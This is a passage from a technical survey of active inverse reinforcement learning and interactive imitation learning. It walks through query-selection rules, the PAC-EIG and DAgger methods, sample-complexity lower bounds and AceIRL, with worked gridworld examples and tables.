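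In the corridor, the leading action has all the weight in cells 2 and 4 but only 90% in cell 3, so the learner asks for the expert's action in cell 3. On the 1,000-cell track, if the candidates are the 999 places where an expert might change direction and all are equally likely, each question rules out about half of the remaining candidates.

Melo and Lopes prove that after t questions the probability of naming the wrong candidate is at most

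|H| × (1 − λ)^t,

where |H| is the number of candidates. To be right with probability 1 − δ, the learner therefore needs no more than (1/λ) × log(|H|/δ) questions, with the natural logarithm. The rate λ is

λ = κ × min{ (1 − c\*)/2, 1/4 }, with κ = g(ĝ − b̂)/ĝ − b(ĝ − b̂)/b̂.

Here g is the probability that the expert gives the right action, b is the probability of each wrong action, and ĝ and b̂ are the learner's estimates. If these values vary between states, the relevant κ is the smallest one. The number c\* measures how uninformative the questions can be, and is below 1 as long as no candidate prescribes the same action everywhere.

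Suppose the expert on the track errs 10% of the time and the learner cautiously assumes 20%. Then κ = 0.375 and λ is about 0.094, so 106 questions give 95% confidence. With a million candidates instead of 999, and the same λ, the number of questions rises only to 180.

The theorem requires that the true reward be on the list, that every candidate have a single best action in each state, and that the learner overestimate the expert's error rate. The candidates must also be "1-neighborly", meaning that any group of states can be reached from any other in steps that each change the best action under at most one candidate. The track meets this condition because the best action differs between two adjacent cells only under the candidate whose turning point lies between them.

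A list that includes every possible policy does not meet it. Melo and Lopes point out that with such a list nothing generalises from one state to another, so the learner must sample every state, and they doubt that active choice can save more than a negligible number of questions. In the earlier example of ten unrelated states, if all ten are open, a learner that picks states at random needs 29 questions on average to cover them. An active learner needs 10, but so does a learner that goes through the states in order.

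In the 2013 experiments, the learner had a list of 500 randomly generated rewards that always included the true one, and an expert who was right 90% of the time. Each result was averaged over 200 runs of 100 questions. On small random problems with 10 states, the method did slightly better than two rivals from 2011, one that asks where the candidates disagree most and one that estimates the expected gain from each answer. The method needed about 10 answers to identify the true reward in a driving task with 16,875 states, and about 20 in a maze of 900 cells with trap rooms. Melo and Lopes suggest that the maze was harder, despite being smaller, because its reward was zero everywhere except at the goal, so many candidates led to similar behaviour.

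Ten answers were enough for 16,875 states mainly because the learner only had to identify one reward from a list of 500. That takes at most nine bits of information, however many states there are. Once the learner had identified the reward, that reward determined what to do in thousands of states it had never asked about. None of these comparisons included a learner that chose its questions at random, so they don't show how much the choice of questions contributed.

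### Where the policy could lose most

The 2009 and 2013 rules treat all disagreements about the best action alike, however much reward the wrong choice would lose. Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019), in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, took the size of that loss into account. Their learner samples rewards from its belief and finds the best policy for the most probable one. For each state, it computes how much that policy would lose under each sampled reward, compared with the best policy for that reward. The state's score is a high quantile of these losses, such as the 95th percentile, which financial analysts call value-at-risk. The learner asks for the expert's action in the state with the highest score and stops when that score falls below a chosen limit.

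In the corridor, the most probable reward has y = 7, so the policy goes left from cell 3. Going left loses 1.8 if y is 12, which has a probability of 10%, so the score in cell 3, the 95th percentile of the loss, is 1.8. The scores in cells 2 and 4 are zero. Once the probability that y is 12 falls below 5%, the score in cell 3 also drops to zero and the learner stops.

Brown and colleagues compared this method with the 2009 rule and with random questions in eight-by-eight gridworlds whose rewards depended on 48 randomly generated features, and found that their method reduced the loss fastest. In a related experiment, where the learner showed its own behaviour and a simulated user marked the good and bad parts, the advantage over random questions was small. They attributed this to the dense features, which made almost any question informative. In a grid with sparse features and barriers, asking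 at random took 3.45 times as many demonstrations on average to bring the worst-case loss below 0.01.

The method also worked outside gridworlds. In a simulated highway, as the learner received more demonstrations of ordinary driving, it asked more about rare and awkward situations. In a table-setting task, a robot had to learn where a person wanted a vase or a spoon. It generated 50 random arrangements and asked about the riskiest. Over 100 trials, it made smaller placement errors than a robot that asked about random arrangements.

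*PAC Apprenticeship Learning* describes a weakness of using value-at-risk to choose where to ask: it counts the whole loss from a starting state onwards, including losses from later mistakes. Suppose one action in a first state gives a reward of 2 and the other −2, and both lead to a second state where one action gives 10 and the other −10. The learner doesn't know which action is better in either state, and runs are equally likely to start in each. A run from the first state passes through both, so its possible loss is larger when the discount factor γ exceeds 0.8, and the learner asks there. With γ = 0.9, that answer reduces the expected regret from 10.5 to 9.5, whereas an answer in the second state would have reduced it to 1.

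### Expected information gain

The rule that maximises expected information gain scores a starting state s by the average, over rewards r drawn from the learner's belief and answers τ that the expert would then give, of

log p(τ | r, s) − log p(τ | s).

The left-hand term is the log-probability of the answer if r is the true reward, and the right-hand term is its log-probability averaged over all the rewards the learner considers possible. An answer may be a single action or a whole trajectory. If all candidate rewards predict the same behaviour, the two terms are equal and the score is zero, however erratic the expert is.

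The rule that Kweon, Hwang and Park proposed in 2023 lacks this property. It scores a state by the entropy of the expert's next action, and it is the rule that got stuck in the jail cell. It also goes wrong in the corridor, because the expert is least predictable in cell 4, where left and right are almost equally good if y is 7.

| Score | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Asks in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
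| Entropy of the expert's policy, bits (2009) | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.47 | any |
| Weight behind the leading action (2013) | 100% | 90% | 100% | cell 3 |
| 95% value-at-risk (2019) | 0 | 1.8 | 0 | cell 3 |
| Entropy of the next action, bits (2023) | 0.19 | 0.59 | 0.86 | cell 4 |
| Expected information gain, bits | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.04 | cell 3 |

The learner estimates the score by simulation. It samples rewards from its belief, simulates an expert for each, and compares how probable each simulated answer is under the reward that produced it with how probable it is under the other sampled rewards. Bajgar and colleagues roughly halved the computation needed for the same result by running more simulations for the starting states that looked most promising.

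They also compared trajectories with single actions. The learner learned more from a whole trajectory than from one action in one state. But trajectories in their tests averaged 8.8 steps, and the learner learned more from that many separately chosen single actions than from one trajectory. Which is better depends on which takes the expert less effort.

### PAC-EIG and its guarantee

If the learner thought that y was either 7 or 9, the best action in each cell would be the same for both values, but the information-gain rule would keep choosing queries until the learner had determined which value was correct. PAC-EIG, the main proposal of *PAC Apprenticeship Learning*, instead measures information about the learned policy's mistakes. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", and the aim is a policy whose regret is below ε with probability at least 1 − δ, according to the learner's own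 belief.

The paper gives an example where measuring information about the policy's total regret fails. Suppose a safe action returns 0, and of two other actions one returns 50 and the other −100, but the learner doesn't know which is which. The safe action is the best bet, and its regret is 50 in either case. The learner has nothing left to learn about the regret, although a single answer from the expert could reduce it to zero.

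PAC-EIG therefore compares the policy's action in each state with every alternative separately. If the alternative is no better, the policy's action is "correct" relative to it. If the alternative is better by less than (1 − γ)ε, the action is "approximately correct", and if it is better by at least that much, "not correct". A question's score is the information its answer is expected to give about all these labels together. In the example with the safe action, the learner doesn't know which alternative makes the policy's action "not correct", so the question scores well. In the example where y is either 7 or 9, every label is already known, so every question scores zero.

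Theorem 1 of the paper shows that the learner cannot run out of informative questions too early. If no policy meets the PAC condition yet, there is a state where one more answer is expected to give at least

EIG_min = δ × (1 − exp(−β(1 − γ)ε))² / ( 4 |A|² (|A| − 1)³ |S| )

of information about the labels, in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). The symbols are:

- ε, the largest regret that the user will accept, and δ, the accepted probability of exceeding it, which may be at most one half;
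- β, the expert's rationality, which the learner must know;
- γ, the discount factor;
- |A|, the number of actions, and |S|, the number of states.

The proof goes as follows.

1. If a policy has a regret of at least ε, then in at least one state its action must be worse than the best one by (1 − γ)ε or more, because smaller losses could not add up to ε.
2. The regret of the current policy reaches ε with a probability above δ, and there are only |S| states, so in some state s the policy makes such a mistake with a probability of at least δ/|S|. Some particular alternative a′ is then better by that much with a probability of at least δ/(|S|(|A| − 1)).
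3. The learner's policy always takes the action most likely to be optimal, so its action in s is optimal with a probability of at least 1/|A|.
4. If a′ is better by (1 − γ)ε, the expert chooses it at least exp(β(1 − γ)ε) times as often as the policy's action. If the policy's action is optimal, the expert chooses a′ no more often than that action. The two possibilities predict different answers, so an answer carries information about which is true.

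For a six-by-six grid, |S| is 36. With four actions, the denominator is 4 × 16 × 27 × 36 = 62,208. The paper's experiments on a grid of this size used β = 4, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1. With these values and δ = 0.1, the bracket is 1 − exp(−0.04), or about 0.039, and

EIG_min = 0.1 × 0.00154 / 62,208 ≈ 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ nats,

which is less than four billionths of a bit. The journal version of *PAC Apprenticeship Learning* has a different denominator, 8|A|³|S|, which gives 8.3 × 10⁻⁹ nats. Its proof measures information about which action is best as well as about the size of the mistake.

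A second theorem uses this to bound the number of questions. The uncertainty in the labels is at most log 3 × |S| × |A| × (|A| − 1) nats, about 475 here, and each question removes at least EIG_min on average until the policy meets the condition. Dividing the maximum uncertainty by EIG_min gives an upper bound of about 190 billion questions. Accepting a regret of 10 instead of 0.1 lowers the bound to about 300 million.

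The paper doesn't claim that the bound is tight, and a learner that doesn't choose its questions can do far better than the bound. In the hard case where one action in every state is better than the other three by exactly 0.01, the threshold (1 − γ)ε, a rough calculation suggests that 48,000 answers per state, or 1.7 million in all, would be enough to identify the best action in all 36 states with 90% confidence. The theorem therefore only rules out failures like the one in the jail cell, and evidence that active choice saves questions has to come from experiments.

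### How well the rules did

The 2025 experiments used three kinds of gridworld, with 16 random instances of each, in which the agent could move in four directions or stay put. The baselines were choosing questions at random and the action-entropy rule. When the expert gave single actions, the baselines also included the 2009 rule and value-at-risk.

On the six-by-six grid with mud, water, lava and a jail, the expert gave whole trajectories. Both rules based on information gain, one about the reward and the other about the policy's mistakes, led to an optimal policy within 10 demonstrations in all 16 instances.

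The ten-by-ten grid had a different random reward in every cell and only two possible starting cells, and the expert gave single actions. Here the best method was a variant of PAC-EIG that weights each mistake by how often the policy visits the state. By the 50th question it had reached zero regret and met the PAC condition for ε = δ = 0.1. Plain PAC-EIG did no better than value-at-risk or the rule about the reward, so the weighting made the difference. (The journal version calls the weighted variant simply PAC-EIG, which hides this.)

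The weighting helped little on an eight-by-eight grid where runs could start anywhere. Both information-gain rules beat the older methods except value-at-risk, which roughly matched them. The action-entropy rule stopped improving after about 50 questions because it kept selecting cells where several actions were about equally good.

These results suggest that active choice helps most when few states matter. The journal version explains that on an n-by-n grid with a fixed number of informative cells, a learner that asks at random needs a number of questions proportional to n², while a learner that can recognise those cells needs the same number on a grid of any size. With four informative cells, asking at random takes an average of 208 questions to cover them all on a ten-by-ten grid and about 5,200 on a fifty-by-fifty grid.

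Fifty questions leave at least half of the 100 cells without an answer. The policy had zero regret from its two starting cells, but the result doesn't show how it would do from a third. A learner that had asked about all 100 cells would have wasted many questions on the original task but would be better prepared for a new starting cell. The active learner can ask more questions if the start changes, as long as it can still ask about any state.

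### When the informative state is off limits

Both theorems assume that the learner may ask for the expert's action at any state. Theorem 1 guarantees that an informative state exists, but if some states are off limits, the learner may be unable to ask there. The limit on the number of questions also depends on this assumption, because its proof requires a gain of at least EIG_min in every round.

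In the example of the corridor and the side room, suppose the learner knows all the rewards in the corridor. In cell 7, either u = 10 and v = 0 or the reverse, with even odds, and one in five deployment runs starts there. Any policy that always steps the same way from cell 7 has an expected regret of 2 with probability one half. For ε = 1 and δ = 0.1, no policy meets the PAC condition, so by Theorem 1 some state must be informative. That state is cell 7, where one answer from an expert with β = 1 would give 0.999 bits, while any question in the corridor would give zero. If the learner can't ask about cell 7, it can ask forever without getting any closer to the PAC condition.

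The calculation is still useful because the learner can score every state, including those where it may not ask, using only its current belief and a model of the expert. It can then compare the highest score overall with the highest score among the states where it may ask. In the example with ten unrelated states, the six open states score zero after six answers, while the four barred states still score one bit each. The learner has then reached the floor, so it can stop asking and report which four states it knows nothing about.

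The warning may not appear if PAC-EIG is weighted by state visits. The weighted version, which performed best on the ten-by-ten grid, multiplies each mistake by how often the policy visits the state, starting from a given distribution of initial states. An engineer could easily supply the training distribution, in which every run starts in the corridor. Cell 7 would then have zero weight and a score of zero, so the score would not reveal the gap.

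Brown and colleagues' stopping rule depends on the same choice. If the learner computes the value-at-risk for every state, cell 7 keeps a score of 10 and the learner never stops. If it checks only the states where training runs can start, the highest score falls to zero once the learner knows the corridor, and the rule accepts a policy that loses 10 in half of all cases from cell 7.

Asking about rewards instead of actions can sometimes overcome this barrier. Melo and Lopes also let the user give the reward of a state instead of demonstrating an action. This option was meant for people who can describe a task but would struggle to perform it, such as someone who wants a robot to get out of a maze that they cannot solve themselves. A person who says that the left side of the side room has a reward of 10 gives the learner information that no demonstration in the corridor could. The access condition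 covers only the expert's actions, so the floor does not limit what such statements can reveal.

### Mud, water and lava

In many environments a barred state is less of a problem because its reward also occurs elsewhere. In the six-by-six grid, for example, all cells of the same type share a reward. Bajgar and colleagues told both the learner and the expert the type of every cell in advance, so the learner had to learn only three penalties, for mud, water and lava, rather than a separate reward for each of the 36 cells. The learner's initial belief about each penalty was uniform between 0 and 100 and independent of the others.

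With shared types, one answer changes the learner's belief about many cells. An optimal expert who walks 20 extra steps to avoid one lava cell reveals a lower limit on the penalty, as in the earlier detour example, and that limit applies to every lava cell, including those where the learner is not allowed to ask. The no-link condition fails, and if the learner has met every barred cell's type in an informative place, barring those cells may lose no information. Shared types also help explain why 10 demonstrations were enough on that grid. In their earlier tests, Bajgar and colleagues found that the useful questions were concentrated in a few cells, so a single well-placed action gave almost as much information as a whole trajectory.

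Asking for the expert's action is usually more informative next to a hazard than on it. In the 2025 gridworlds, an agent collects a cell's reward whichever action it takes there, so an expert already in lava receives the penalty whatever it does next. The expert's choice to enter the cell or go around it is what reveals the penalty. A learner that can't ask inside one lava cell therefore loses little information if it can still ask in the surrounding cells. It loses more if it can't ask anywhere in an isolated room that has its own rewards.

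Shared types do not help with a type that never appears in training. Suppose some cells at deployment are ice, and the learner's belief about the extra cost of ice is also uniform between 0 and 100 and independent of the rest. Asking about mud, water and lava does not change that belief, however many questions the learner asks. If the robot must choose between one ice cell and a detour of 20 extra steps, it takes the detour, because it expects ice to cost 50. If its initial belief was reasonable, this is a good choice, with an expected regret of only 2. If ice is in fact harmless, the robot loses 20 every time it faces this choice.

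Here too, high scores can warn the designer that something is missing, but only if the learner's model includes ice. If the deployment map shows ice cells with an unknown penalty, the cells beside them get high scores. If the designer left ice out of the list of types and the robot's software labels those cells as water, the learner will treat their penalty as known, and no score will be high.

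## Asking the expert along the learner's own path

Asking about an arbitrary state requires someone to put the expert there, or to describe the state well enough for the expert to answer. With a car or a robot, it is often easier to let the learner control it while the expert says, at each moment, what the expert would have done. The learner then gets answers only about states it reaches itself. Its questions still depend on earlier answers, because those answers shape the policy that determines which states it reaches.

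### DAgger

The best-known method of this kind is DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) introduced in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*.

1. The expert performs the task, and the learner trains a policy to predict the expert's action from the state.
2. The learner runs its policy, and the expert supplies the action it would have taken in each state along the way.
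3. The learner adds these pairs to all the earlier ones, trains a new policy on the whole collection, and goes back to step 2.

After a fixed number of rounds, the learner keeps the policy that does best on validation data.

A learner that stops after step 1 is doing behaviour cloning. It trains on the states the expert visits but acts in the states it reaches itself, and a single mistake can take it to states the demonstrations don't cover. If it errs with probability ε per step in the expert's states, it can make as many as εH² mistakes over a run of H steps, because an early mistake can lead to mistakes at every later step.

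In the corridor, if every run starts in cell 3, behaviour cloning gets no data about cell 4, and a robot that slips into that cell has to guess. With DAgger, the first time the robot strays into cell 4 during training, the expert tells it to go right.

Ross and his co-authors saw the same pattern in two video games. In a racing game, a human expert steered a kart around a floating track with no barrier at the edge. More laps of expert driving did not improve behaviour cloning, because the laps were very similar and did not show how to recover from a mistake. DAgger's policy stopped falling off after 15 rounds of one lap each. In Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a planning program, the cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before an obstacle, so no demonstration showed what to do right next to one. DAgger's learner also got stuck, but this happened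 during training, when the expert could supply the actions needed to get free.

The learner's own path is not always the best source of questions. Mario got slightly further on average when the expert took over some of the time in the early rounds (3,030 units of distance instead of 2,980). Ross and colleagues suggest that a learner acting alone collected too much data from the few places where it got stuck.

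### Copying a policy and inferring a reward

DAgger looks for a policy that agrees with the expert in the states the policy itself visits, without inferring a reward. Its performance guarantees hold for any cost between 0 and 1 per step. A policy that copies the expert well is enough if the environment stays the same, but a reward function could also guide the learner in a new one.

A lower bound for copying that holds for every way of turning a transcript into a policy also applies to inverse reinforcement learning, because inferring a reward and then computing the best policy for it is one such way. The expert's answers along the learner's path can also reveal more about the reward than the expert's own runs do. In the corridor, for example, the expert's answer in cell 4 gives the lower limit on the reward for reaching cell 5, a limit that its own walks from cell 3 do not provide.

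### A lower bound for learners that must follow a path

Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, asked how well any learner can do with N episodes of H steps each. In their no-interaction setting, the learner receives N complete episodes of the expert acting. In their active setting, the learner acts for N episodes itself, learns the expert's exact action in every state it visits, and may change its policy at any point. In both settings, the learner starts without knowing the dynamics. The reward at each step is between 0 and 1, so a policy's total reward can't fall more than H below the expert's.

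They construct a family of tasks with |S| states that is hard for every learner.

- The expert's action is drawn at random for each state and each time step, with all actions equally likely. What the expert does in a state at step 5 therefore reveals nothing about the same state at step 6.
- The starting distribution gives each of |S| − 2 rare states a probability of 1/(N + 1). One common state takes the rest, and no run starts in the remaining state, the bad state.
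- The expert's action pays 1 and leads to a new state drawn from the starting distribution. Any other action pays nothing and leads to the bad state, where every action pays nothing and the run stays until it ends.

The expert collects H, the most anyone could, so it is optimal and a learner's shortfall against it equals the learner's regret. The proof is then as follows.

1. During training, the active learner can do no better than follow the expert's advice. If it takes another action, it lands in the bad state and learns nothing useful for the rest of the episode. Its N episodes are therefore worth at most N runs by the expert, which is what the no-interaction learner already has.
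2. A given rare state fails to appear at a given time step in all N runs with probability (1 − 1/(N + 1))^N, which is always at least 1/e, or about 37%.
3. Every expert policy that agrees with the answers so far makes the transcript equally probable. Where the learner has no answer, all actions remain equally likely to be the expert's, so any guess is right with probability 1/|A|.
4. At each step after training, the learner therefore meets a rare state without an answer with probability at least (|S| − 2)/(e(N + 1)), which is proportional to |S|/N when there are more than a few states. A wrong guess costs all the remaining reward, about H/2 on average, and there are H steps at which it can happen.

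Multiplying these together gives

regret ≳ min{ H, |S| H² / N },

where ≳ hides a constant factor. Step 3 is the transcript argument applied to one state and one time step, with the randomly drawn expert making sure that no answer elsewhere helps.

Rajaraman and his co-authors also prove that behaviour cloning achieves this rate when the expert is deterministic. In the worst case, then, querying the expert along the learner's path improves on behaviour cloning by at most a constant factor.

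### Ten states and a hundred steps

With ten states, two actions and episodes of 100 steps, the bound after 10,000 episodes is 10 × 100² / 10,000 = 10 out of a possible 100, ignoring constants. With fewer than |S|H = 1,000 episodes, |S|H²/N exceeds 100, the most any policy can lose, so the minimum in the formula caps the bound at 100.

The formula indicates how the loss changes with N, H and |S|, but it is a poor guide to the size of the loss because the constants matter a good deal. In this family, the expected loss of the best possible learner can be calculated directly, and it is only 0.74 after 10,000 episodes.

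The last column of the table adds a permanent gap. After deployment, one run in 100 starts in an eleventh state that works like the others but never occurs in training.

| Episodes N | Bound without constants | Best learner's loss | Loss with the eleventh state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100 | 13.5 | 13.9 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 7.1 | 7.5 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.74 | 1.24 |
| 100,000 | 1 | 0.07 | 0.57 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.51 |

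Without the eleventh state, ten times as many episodes eventually cut the loss to a tenth. The rare states are training states that the learner happens not to have met, so the information floor is zero. The eleventh state is an unseen state, where the learner guesses wrong half the time and loses all 100. This adds 0.5 to the average loss however long the learner trains.

The two problems differ more than the table suggests, because each row uses a new environment whose rare states are less likely than those in the row before. In any fixed environment, the loss shrinks much faster. If the rare states keep their probability from the 10,000-episode row, 100,000 episodes reduce the loss to about 0.0001.

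The learner has difficulty because it must wait for the rare states to turn up. If it could ask about any state at any time step, it would need 900 questions to bring its regret to zero, one for each of the nine ordinary states at each of the 100 steps. When it can ask only along its own path, it has a million answers after 10,000 episodes, but nearly all are about the common state. On average, it still lacks an answer for about 294 of the 800 combinations of rare state and time step.

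### What known dynamics change

Mistakes do so much damage in these tasks because the learner can't recover from them. A learner that knew where its actions led often could, just as a driver who leaves the road can steer back towards it. Rajaraman and his co-authors therefore also studied a learner that receives N expert runs and a full description of the dynamics. The hard family above would not be hard for this learner, because it could work out from the dynamics which action avoids the bad state, which the expert never visits.

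Their algorithm, MIMIC-MD, splits the demonstrations into two halves. It copies the expert exactly in every state that appears in one half. It uses the other half to estimate how often the expert takes each action in each state after leaving those familiar states. Because it knows the dynamics, it can compute the same frequencies for any policy of its own, and it chooses the policy that matches the expert's most closely. Against a deterministic expert, its regret is at most of order

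min{ H √(|S|/N), |S| H^(3/2) / N }.

With ten states, 100 steps and 10,000 episodes, and again ignoring constants, this is 1 instead of 10.

Rajaraman and colleagues show in the same paper that regret of order |S|H/N remains in the worst case. They use tasks in which each run stays in its starting state. If that state was missing from the demonstrations, the learner has to guess at every step, and knowing the dynamics doesn't help because no action leads to another state. A follow-up paper by Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021), *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally*, shows that the exponent 3/2 is also unavoidable in general. With three or more states, every learner has regret of order H^(3/2)/N on some task.

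The follow-up paper also has a result about inferring rewards. A learner that merely copies does not need to assume that the expert is optimal. This assumption does not improve the worst-case rate when the dynamics are unknown, but it can help a lot when they are known. For tasks with three states that give a reward only at the end, Rajaraman and colleagues give an algorithm that uses the assumption to achieve a regret of order 1/N, ignoring logarithms, however long the episodes are.

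### When the expert can recover from a mistake

Even the expert cannot leave the bad state. The main reply to the 2020 lower bound is that many real mistakes are easier to undo. A task is μ-recoverable if taking one wrong action and then letting the expert finish never reduces the total reward by more than μ. In the hard family, μ is as large as H, but it may be small on a wide road, where a driver can correct a brief swerve.

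Ross and his co-authors had already proved that if a policy errs with probability ε per step in the states it visits itself, it loses at most μHε. If ε is 0.001, H is 100 and μ is 2, that limit is 0.2, compared with εH² = 10 for a cloned policy with the same error rate in the expert's states. But these limits don't show how many episodes a learner needs to reach a given error rate, and that number could differ between a learner that interacts with the expert and one that doesn't.

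Rajaraman, Han and colleagues settled this in *On the Value of Interaction and Function Approximation in Imitation Learning* (2021). Their active learner runs its current policy once per round and uses the mistakes in that run to update the policy. These mistakes also give an unbiased estimate of the policy's error rate in the states it visits. After N rounds, the learner picks one of its N policies at random for each episode. Its error rate is of order |S|/N, so its regret is of order μ|S|H/N. They show that once N is at least |S|H, no active learner can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors.

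Without interaction, the worst-case regret is still of order |S|H²/N, even if the task is recoverable. The proof adds an exit to the bad state, an action that leads back to the ordinary states. The expert never enters the bad state, so its demonstrations never show which action this is, and if there are at least H actions to choose from, the learner may not find it before the episode ends. An active learner that falls into the bad state during training can ask the expert what to do there.

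Ignoring constants, with ten states, 100 steps, 10,000 episodes and μ = 2, the active rate is 0.2 and the passive rate is 10. The active learner needs 2,000 episodes to reach a rate of 1, and the passive learner needs 100,000. *Toward the Fundamental Limits* and *On the Value of Interaction* are consistent because the two rates are the same when μ equals H.

*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) gives small examples in which the advantage depends on how long the expert needs to recover from a mistake. Behaviour cloning can lose εH² even when the expert could recover in a single step. If recovery takes k steps, DAgger's loss is of order kHε. If recovery is impossible, every method can lose as much as behaviour cloning.

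Recoverability reduces the loss from a wrong guess, but it doesn't tell the learner what the expert would do in a state it hasn't asked about. Suppose a wrong step in the eleventh state loses at most 2 and leads back to states where the learner knows what to do. The permanent part of the loss then falls from 0.5 to at most 0.01. This doesn't help in the side room, because the robot can't correct its choice in cell 7.

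### How bad behaviour cloning has to be

The growth with H² in the no-interaction setting depends on an expert whose action in the same state can change arbitrarily from one time step to the next. If the expert in the ten-state example always took the same action in the same state, each episode would give the learner 100 chances to learn what to do in a given rare state, instead of one chance for each time step. In the environment from the 10,000-episode row, about 100 episodes would then reduce the loss to 0.74 without any interaction.

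Rajaraman and colleagues prove a more general version in *On the Value of Interaction*. Their expert scores each action by a weighted sum of d known features and takes the highest-scoring one. If the weights can differ at every time step, their bound for behaviour cloning is of order dH²/N, ignoring logarithms. A learner that only watches the expert can reduce this to dH/N when the weights stay the same throughout. Neither bound depends on the number of states, because the features let the learner predict actions in states it has never seen. The features therefore break a no-link condition, which can help more than interaction does.

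An earlier analysis gave one version of DAgger a worse guarantee than behaviour cloning, which would make the extra effort of interaction hard to justify. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2024) proves that a different version, in which the expert annotates whole runs by the learner, needs no more data than behaviour cloning in the worst case, even when mistakes cannot be undone. An engineer would still need some reason to think that mistakes can be corrected before expecting it to do much better.

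*Beyond Conservatism* (2026) uses recoverability to decide where a learner should explore. The learner builds a model of the dynamics and uses it to predict several steps ahead. It then sends a separate policy to explore states that matter for recovering from mistakes and where the model is uncertain. On two collections of simulated control tasks, this improved imitation for the same amount of interaction. The exploration also improved the model around likely mistakes, which gave the learner some of the advantage that, in the 2020 analysis, comes from knowing the dynamics from the start.

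## States the learner cannot reach

A learner that infers an expert's reward, rather than just copying the expert, needs to know where each action leads as well as what the expert does. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of an agent at a junction of four paths, each leading to a different object. The expert recommends the path to a carrot. The expert may like carrots best, or may prefer the treasure at the end of another path but doubt that the agent would get there. To tell which, the agent has to find out how hard the paths are.

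When the dynamics are unknown, the learner has to collect data on them as well as on the expert. How much it can learn depends on whether it can query any state, must explore from a starting point, or has only recorded data.

### Sampling any state and action

With a generative model, the learner chooses a state, an action and a time step, and receives a sample of the next state along with the expert's action. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked how many samples it takes to estimate the whole feasible reward set this way. They compare the estimated set with the true one by the Hausdorff distance, which is the largest gap between a reward in either set and the closest reward in the other. The gap between two rewards is their largest difference at any state, action and time step. The learner succeeds if the distance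 is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

They prove that on some problems every learner needs a number of samples of at least the order of

H³ |S| |A| (log(1/δ) + |S|) / ε²,

where H is the horizon. Halving ε quadruples this number, and so, roughly, does doubling the number of states once |S| is much larger than log(1/δ). If the dynamics are the same at every time step, H³ becomes H².

The bound holds even for a learner that already knows the expert's policy, because the dynamics alone can be hard to learn. In one of the hard problems, every action leads to a good state or a bad one with equal probability, except for one action that reaches the good state slightly more often. The expert doesn't take that action, so a reward that favours reaching the good state is feasible only if it also penalises that action. The learner therefore has to find out which action it is. Telling a 51%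 chance from a 50% one with 95% reliability takes about 27,000 tries, and the learner must test every action.

Metelli and colleagues prove that a method that samples every combination of state, action and time step equally often, stopping when its confidence intervals are narrow enough, exceeds this lower bound only by logarithmic factors. The bound also covers learners that choose each sample based on earlier ones, so in the worst case adaptive choice can't reduce the number of samples by more than those factors. One reason is that all states count equally towards the target, whereas only a few mattered in the gridworlds where active querying did well. Metelli and colleagues leave open how much easier the task becomes on less difficult problems.

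These results assume an optimal expert, so any action the expert takes counts as optimal. A Boltzmann-rational expert takes every action with some probability, so a learner that applied this method to one would eventually conclude that all actions are equally good.

### Exploring from the starting state

If the learner has to begin where the environment begins, it needs a less strict target. Metelli and colleagues point out that some states may be almost unreachable, so a learner can't estimate the reward accurately everywhere. They suggest averaging the error over the states a policy visits, and using the policy for which this average is largest. Suppose the estimate is wrong by 10 at one state, and the policy most likely to reach that state does so only once in a million runs. That error counts as 0.00001, and an error in the side room counts as zero.

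AceIRL, the algorithm in *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, works without a generative model. It moves through the environment, and in each state it visits, the expert recommends an action. The algorithm repeats the following steps.

1. It counts where each action has led and what the expert has recommended, and estimates the dynamics and the expert's policy from these counts.
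2. For each state s, action a and time step h, it computes how far its estimate of the reward could be from a feasible one:

   C_h(s, a) = (H − h) R_max × min{ 1, 2√(2ℓ/n) }.

   Here R_max is the largest possible reward, n is the number of times it has tried a in s at step h, and ℓ grows logarithmically with n and with the size of the problem.
3. It adds up these widths along the futures that its estimated dynamics P̂ allow, working backwards from the end of the run:

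   E_h(s, a) = C_h(s, a) + Σ P̂(s′ | s, a) max E_{h+1}(s′, a′).

The sum runs over next states s′, the maximum over next actions a′, and the total is capped at (H − h) R_max. The result is an upper bound on how much reward the learner could lose from that point on because of the remaining errors.
4. It chooses a policy for exploring. A simple version, AceIRL Greedy, takes the actions with the largest E, as if uncertainty were a reward. The full version predicts how much each exploration policy would narrow the intervals and picks the one that should leave the least uncertainty about policies that could still be optimal. This is a convex optimisation problem, which standard software can solve.
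5. It follows the chosen policy for a fixed number of episodes. It stops once four times the bound at the starting state is no more than ε.

The intervals are conservative. With δ = 0.1 on a grid with 36 cells, four actions and 20 time steps, C stays at its maximum until the learner has tried an action 192 times in the same cell at the same time step.

Up to logarithmic factors, AceIRL needs at most H⁵ R_max² |S| |A| / ε² samples. This equals the paper's bound for uniform sampling with a generative model, so having to explore does not weaken the worst-case guarantee. The full version of AceIRL has a second bound, which can be smaller when the best action is clearly better than the alternatives.

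The guarantee can fall below the lower bound of Metelli and colleagues because the two results use different criteria. With 1,000 states and 20 steps, H⁵|S||A| is smaller than H³|S|²|A|, even though exploring can't be easier than sampling at will. Metelli and colleagues require the estimated set to be accurate for the worst reward in either set, whereas they describe the AceIRL analysis as comparing each set with one reference reward from the other, which is a simpler problem.

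The experiments measured how many samples each method needed to find a reasonably good policy, defined as one with a regret of at most 0.4 on a scale where 0 is the best possible policy and 1 the worst. Four Paths is a version of the crossroads example, with random dynamics and a reward at the end of one path. The numbers are averages over 50 runs.

| Environment | Uniform sampling, generative model | Random exploration | AceIRL Greedy | Full AceIRL |
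|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Paths | 1,900 | 17,840 | 24,180 | 10,780 |
| Double Chain | 1,980 | 23,640 | 16,240 | 11,580 |
| Chain | 78 | 161 | 153 | 142 |
| Gridworld | 43 | 45 | 46 | 48 |

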